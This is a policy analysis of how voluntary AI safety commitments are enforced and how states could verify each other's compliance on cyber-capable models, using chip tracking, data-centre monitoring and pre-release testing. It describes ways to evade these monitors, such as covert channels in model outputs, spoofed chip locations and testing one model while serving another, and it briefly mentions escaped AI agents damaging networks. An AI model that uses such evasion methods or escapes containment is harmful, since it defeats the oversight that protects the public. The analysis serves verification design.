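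The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a sound legal basis for policing voluntary commitments. It treats a statement as deceptive if the statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. American companies could once certify that they followed European privacy principles under a voluntary arrangement called Safe Harbor, and the FTC brought dozens of cases against firms that falsely claimed to be certified. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising stronger encryption than it provided.

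The power works best on precise claims of fact. If a developer announced that it had hired an external auditor when it had not, the FTC would have a straightforward case. A claim to have "robust" controls is much harder to disprove, since the company could point to whatever controls it had. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That should be possible when a bank buys a model partly because of its developer's safety record, but it is less obvious for someone using a free chatbot.

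Deception law makes it risky for a company to break a promise secretly, but the company can usually withdraw the promise openly without violating the law. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was weakening its pledge to pause, customers who read the new policy could not say the company had misled them about the old one. Companies also have an incentive to make vaguer promises if regulators can sue them over clear ones.

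Penalties come slowly, and a case could easily continue after the models it concerned are no longer in use. A first case usually ends in an order that governs the company's future conduct, and large fines follow only if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

The victims of a runaway model may not have relied on any promise either. The harm to Hugging Face did not come from believing a statement by OpenAI. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and this power may suit such cases better. According to Baker Botts, an FTC investigation of several leading AI companies covers both unfair and deceptive practices, and lawyers expect it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Those documents could reveal more about the companies' conduct than a public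 report does, if the FTC releases what it finds.

The Cato Institute likes the accord overall but has serious reservations about how the government would enforce it. Nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are robust, or whether a company that passes its audit is safe from legal action. The punishment could be a fine or something closer to the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June. Cato warns that without clear limits, the executive has wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. Andrew Ferguson's two roles add to this concern. He chairs the FTC, which would enforce the accord, and helps run its political side as vice chair of the White House task force on AI.

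Cato also notes that a new developer could decline to sign, and that smaller companies had no part in writing rules that may eventually apply to them. Courts could solve the first problem. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. If an agent escaped from a small developer's test and damaged a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer had no outside auditor when its largest competitors all did. A judge could reject the comparison, and it would come up only after the damage, but the developer's insurers would probably notice the risk earlier.

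Cato sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors who hold no government licence. This avoids a slow licensing system, and few people yet have the skills to qualify for a licence. But it also lets a company change auditors after a critical report, and outsiders might never learn why.

### How a law can harden a promise

Legislators can make a voluntary promise binding without writing its contents themselves. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains and can change it, but it has to publish the new version and explain its reasons within 30 days. The fine is small for companies of this size, and the state can impose it only if it discovers the violation.

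Illinois will address that last problem by requiring independent audits from 2028. A company can leave the White House accord, or let its auditor's contract lapse, without breaking any law. Once the law requires audits, a company can no longer legally drop them because of new leadership or pressure from a competitor. The requirement also covers companies that never volunteered, which answers part of Cato's objection about developers that do not sign.

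How much such an audit reveals will depend on terms that voluntary arrangements have only begun to work out. An auditor needs a standard stricter than the company's own intentions, access to logs and unreleased models, and some protection against being replaced for reporting bad news. The public needs at least a summary that the company has not edited. The agreements with METR and Apollo already include versions of several of these terms, so Illinois should have more than a year of experience to draw on by 2028. If those evaluators find that redactions or missing data kept them from reaching a conclusion, Illinois will know which powers its auditors need.

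## Can states verify one another's compliance?

An auditor can examine an AI company if the company agrees or its own government requires it. A government cannot impose audits on a rival state's companies or intelligence agencies. To check whether another state is following a norm, it has to rely on what it can observe from outside, what its spies find, and what the other state agrees to show.

### Why cyber norms are hard to check

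During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites, but a cyber weapon is a file that its owner can copy in seconds, keep on a disconnected laptop and delete before an inspector arrives. Even finding an exploit would prove little, because defenders also write exploits to test their own systems.

Inspection may also make an exploit useless, because the other side can patch the flaw once it has seen the exploit, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. Governments therefore keep their cyber tools and operations secret. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020), a paper based on a workshop of officials, company staff and academics, concludes that this secrecy makes it hard to tell which norms states follow and which they only endorse. For example, states seemed to be leaving financial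 data intact, but it was less clear whether they were holding back from attacking critical infrastructure. Russia reportedly attacked Ukrainian infrastructure after its own expert had agreed to the UN norms.

The remaining evidence comes from attacks themselves. Investigators first work out which machines and code an attacker used, then who controlled them, and then whether that person worked for a government. Attackers can mislead them at each step by routing traffic through other countries, using someone else's tools or hiring criminals. The NotPetya malware struck in June 2017, but the American and British governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility. Governments rarely publish their best evidence because it could reveal how they obtained it, so other countries have to decide whom to believe.

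Cyber-capable models could make attribution harder. Investigators often link attacks through reused code, but a model can write new code for each target. If the attacker used a model hosted by a company, the company may be able to identify the account from its logs, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no such record.

### What chips change

Frontier models are easier to track than exploits because training them, or serving them to millions of people, takes thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact as the basis for a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese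 open-weight model, so it goes much further than any norm discussed for cyber-capable models. But a less strict agreement could use the same methods to locate and monitor chips.

Few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new chip.

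States would find it harder to track the chips afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but chips have no such signature. A chip count also shows how much computing power a country has but not how the country uses it, because a data centre training a model to write exploits looks the same from outside as one training a model to write letters.

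### Six ways to check what a data centre is doing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain in detail how a state could look inside. In their RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, one party declares its large computing clusters and what it used them for. The other party then has to establish four things:

- the declared work really produced the declared models and outputs;
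- the models, data and code meet the agreed rules;
- the known data centres did no other large job;
- there are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the easiest of the four checks to evade, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What it observes | Deception it could catch | Readiness |
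|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, models and data that a chip processes | A false account of how a developer trained or tested a model | Some features are common, but probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | An undeclared job on a declared cluster | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | More computing than the declared work needs | The methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
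| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Any cheating that needs many people | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | What employees reveal under questioning | Cover stories that do not match | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Hidden sites and false declarations | Already in use, with uncertain results |

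Chip-based checks would give the most complete view. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed encrypted information into an agreed program that releases only the result. One state could then test another's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test to the developer. AISI has tried a version of this with Anthropic.

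Verification that relies on the chips is difficult because the party under inspection owns them and can attack them in its own building. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. A government could mount much stronger attacks. A flaw in the hardware itself is usually permanent, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust features that the other's companies might have designed.

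Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can inspect them before installation. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts check whether it fits the declared work. The most informative connections are often built into the same package as the chips, so tapping them would require manufacturers to change their designs. Taps also reveal little about encrypted data unless the owner shares the keys.

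Inspectors use analog sensors to compare a cluster's total activity with what its owner has declared. If the declared training should have used 60% of the available computing power and the meter readings suggest that the chips were fully occupied, the owner has to explain the other 40%. To check that the declared work is real, inspectors rerun random parts of it on a separate cluster. The inspecting side runs that cluster, while the inspected side guards the building and limits what information leaves. No meter is perfect, and on a cluster of 100,000 chips, an error of 1% could hide the work of 1,000.

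The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would involve many potential informants. A small, closely watched team could keep a secret more easily, and AI is reducing the number of engineers a project needs. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but third countries cannot easily check the agencies' findings.

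Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system if researchers solve a long list of problems. They acknowledge that until then, a cheating state could probably get around the technical layers. They outline plausible answers to the problems they found, but states will not know whether the answers work until skilled attackers have tried to defeat them.

Baker and colleagues also leave out small-scale computing, which they define as anything below thousands of chips running for several months. This matters a great deal for cyber norms because training a frontier model falls within their scope, but using one for an attack usually does not, as the low cost of the runs on AISI's Zero Energy range suggests. They do not try to decide what the rules should say, which organisation should check compliance or how to punish a state that breaks the rules.

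### Finding the chips

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to detect chip smuggling. One is to measure how quickly a chip replies to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which makes it hard for another device to reply in its place.

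The server network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and Nvidia is developing a version. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously passed a bill to require location checks on exported chips. However, the method works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. A smuggler could also slow the replies to obscure the chip's location, use faster connections to make it appear closer, or take over one of the servers.

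Physical inspections are more intrusive, and inspectors can still be fooled. US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro set up non-working replicas with copied serial numbers after sending the real equipment to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and confirm the identity of everyone they meet.

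They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An exporter can make this a condition of sale, but a rival state would have to agree to it. China also makes its own AI chips, which American export conditions would not cover.

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites need distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

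The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state that tried to hide a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips. The scheme by Baker and colleagues covers clusters as small as a few thousand chips, so satellites could miss many of the sites it covers. The scheme would then depend on chip records and informants to find them.

### Recording what leaves a data centre

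*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for data centres that inspectors already know about. It would sit on a data centre's external connections and compute a cryptographic hash of the content that passed through. The inspecting state would receive the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick a hash at random, have the owner send the matching data to a secure facility, and check that the declared model produced it. If the owner misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

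The design also requires less trust between the two sides. Optical splitters give each a copy of what the device sends, so neither has to rely on a processor that the other might have tampered with. But Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete device, and it works only if the data centre has no other outside connection. The device would make it harder to get a secret job's results out, but would not stop the job from running.

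A determined owner could still hide information in small variations in a model's answers. The researchers estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They hope to close this channel by making the model's calculations exactly repeatable.

Even a much smaller leak would matter for cyber-capable models, because an exploit can be tiny. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could send out about one kilobit a day by faking hardware failures. Sending out a two-kilobyte exploit would then take about 16 days. The device is therefore better suited to detecting the theft of a model than its secret use to write exploits.

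### Five norms and the evidence for each

The table applies these methods to five candidate norms. A norm is "checkable" if another state would probably discover a deliberate violation with the means available today, and "partly checkable" if it would discover only some kinds of violation.

| Norm | Observable evidence | Who could see it | How a violation could stay hidden | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
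| Test before release | Published results, a tester's statement and a dated hash of the weights | The developer and tester; other states see what they publish | The developer tests one version and releases another | Partly checkable |
| Delay open weights | The date when the files appear online | Anyone | The developer gives early copies to its government or selected customers | Checkable, if the waiting period starts with a public event |
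| Restrict access to vetted users | Whether the developer turns away unvetted applicants | Applicants; only the developer and its cloud provider see who gets in | An approved user shares access, or a state agency has a secret account | Partly checkable |
| Report containment failures | The developer's report and traces on a victim's systems | The developer, and perhaps the victim | The developer says nothing and the victim does not notice | Not checkable |
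| Do not use models against critical infrastructure | Damage, malicious code and hosting companies' logs | The victim, security firms and intelligence agencies | The intruder does no visible damage, or uses a proxy or a private copy of a model | Partly checkable |

The delay norm is the easiest to verify because a violation is a public act. It still needs a starting point that other states can see. They can count 90 days from the launch of a hosted version, but not from the day a developer privately finished training.

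The norm of reporting containment failures is the hardest to verify because a country with no failures looks the same as one that hides them. Even the victims may not know about a failure, as Anthropic's breaches showed. Outsiders can sometimes prove that a developer failed to report an incident, but they cannot confirm that it reported everything.

The last norm would be easier to check if it covered attacks by any means, not only those that use AI models. Investigators may be able to show that a government damaged a power grid, but the proof that it used AI is probably on the attacker's own computers.

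Attributing an attack to a government is also difficult when a company's model caused it. Baker and colleagues suggest relying on reporting duties, since a government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do. If it stays silent, others could treat it as complicit. The attack on Hugging Face shows the danger of this approach, because a government may stay silent about a violation that even the developer has not noticed. A fairer rule would presume complicity only after a government failed to act on a specific warning.

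### Testing before release, step by step

Suppose China wants to be sure that an American developer tested a new closed model before releasing it. It first needs to know which model the promise covers. The developer could already compute a hash of the weights before testing and send it to China, which would record the date. Like the hashes Anthropic published for undisclosed flaws, the hash would commit the developer to one version without revealing it. The developer should also hash the filters, instructions and tools it supplies with the model in the same way.

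China would then need evidence that the test took place and the result is genuine. In the strongest version, the weights would go to a secure cluster where both sides could confirm the weights' hash. The cluster would run the agreed tests and release only the scores. American officials would probably refuse to send the weights to a cluster run by China, and China would have little reason to trust one run by the United States. A testing body in a third country might be acceptable to both. Baker and colleagues think parties may trust a third party more easily, though it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence resources. Both governments might also hold back their best tests, because these could reveal flaws they hoped to exploit.

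The third step is to check that the product runs the tested model. Chinese researchers could buy access, save some answers and ask the third party to reproduce them with the tested weights. The developer would have to record the exact settings, because random choices and small rounding differences between chips can make the same model give different answers. It would also have to submit a new hash whenever it changed the model, including when it compressed the weights to make them cheaper to run.

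The developer might also recognise researchers who buy access, from their internet addresses or their questions, and use the tested model only for their requests. A random sample of all customers' traffic would be much better evidence. If the developer used a different model for 5% of requests, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. But to draw such a sample, inspectors would need something like the device designed by Cankaya and colleagues, and a way to protect customers' data.

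Finally, China would want to know whether the developer had given an untested model to its own staff or to an American agency. Checks on customers' traffic could not show this. Inspectors would have to account for all the developer's large clusters and look for hidden ones, which means carrying out the whole scheme.

The third step is much easier for an open-weight model. Anyone can download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the hash of the tested version. It would therefore be easier for the United States to confirm that a Chinese developer had published the tested model than for China to check an American company's hosted product. Chinese negotiators might reasonably object to a norm that exposed Chinese developers to more scrutiny than American ones.

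For now, the best evidence would be a dated hash and a signed statement from a respected outside tester. China would still have to trust the tester about the results and the developer about what it deployed. This evidence would be enough to expose some false claims, but a determined developer could evade the norm.

### Small models, stolen weights and secret programmes

Chip monitoring works best for the newest and largest models, and becomes less useful as better algorithms and hardware allow developers to achieve the same abilities with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread, and do not expect it to keep any particular ability out of reach indefinitely. Chip monitoring already cannot cover a small open-weight model adapted for attacks, because adapting and running such a model can take very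 few chips.

Even a state that declared every data centre honestly could be the source of a model that a thief stole and used in an attack. The developer might not know about the theft or might be reluctant to admit it, and the victim's government might suspect that the claim of theft was a cover story. Baker and colleagues suggest that future hardware could keep weights encrypted so that only approved chips could run them. That would make stolen copies much less useful, but it relies on the same chip security that is still too weak.

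Secret military use is the hardest to verify. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other inspect its intelligence agencies' computers. An agency could also adapt an existing model and run it on a system small enough to fit in a shipping container. Espionage might uncover such a programme, but the state that found it might keep quiet to protect its source. Many such programmes would not break the norms on release or access, because those norms are mainly for developers. A norm on how states use models would apply, but other governments might learn of a violation only after an attack.

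### Are hotlines worth having without verification?

Ruhl and colleagues describe confidence-building measures as one of the three pillars of the UN's approach to cybersecurity, alongside international law and voluntary norms. These measures include hotlines, contact lists and advance notices. They can help even if neither side can check whether the other is keeping its promises, for example by letting one state warn another early about an escaped agent.

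A hotline can deliver a clear warning, but it cannot make a government comply. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a direct line for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had already been doing so.

Notices are more useful when the recipient can check them later. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Each could detect the other's launches, so a false notice would soon have damaged its sender's credibility. Similarly, if a notice says that a company will publish a model's weights on a particular date, anyone can see whether it does. Other governments should put little trust in a notice that a country has had no containment failures, because they have no similar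 way to check it.

The main risk is that governments treat these measures as proof of compliance. It would be a mistake, for example, to relax controls on chip exports in return for notices that nobody can check. The measures still take little enough effort to be worth adopting for their own sake, and allies could try them first. Britain and Canada, for instance, could exchange dated hashes of the models their testers examine and compare them with hashes of the versions developers later release. They would soon learn how often a model changes after testing, which negotiators would need to know before proposing the same exchange to a rival.
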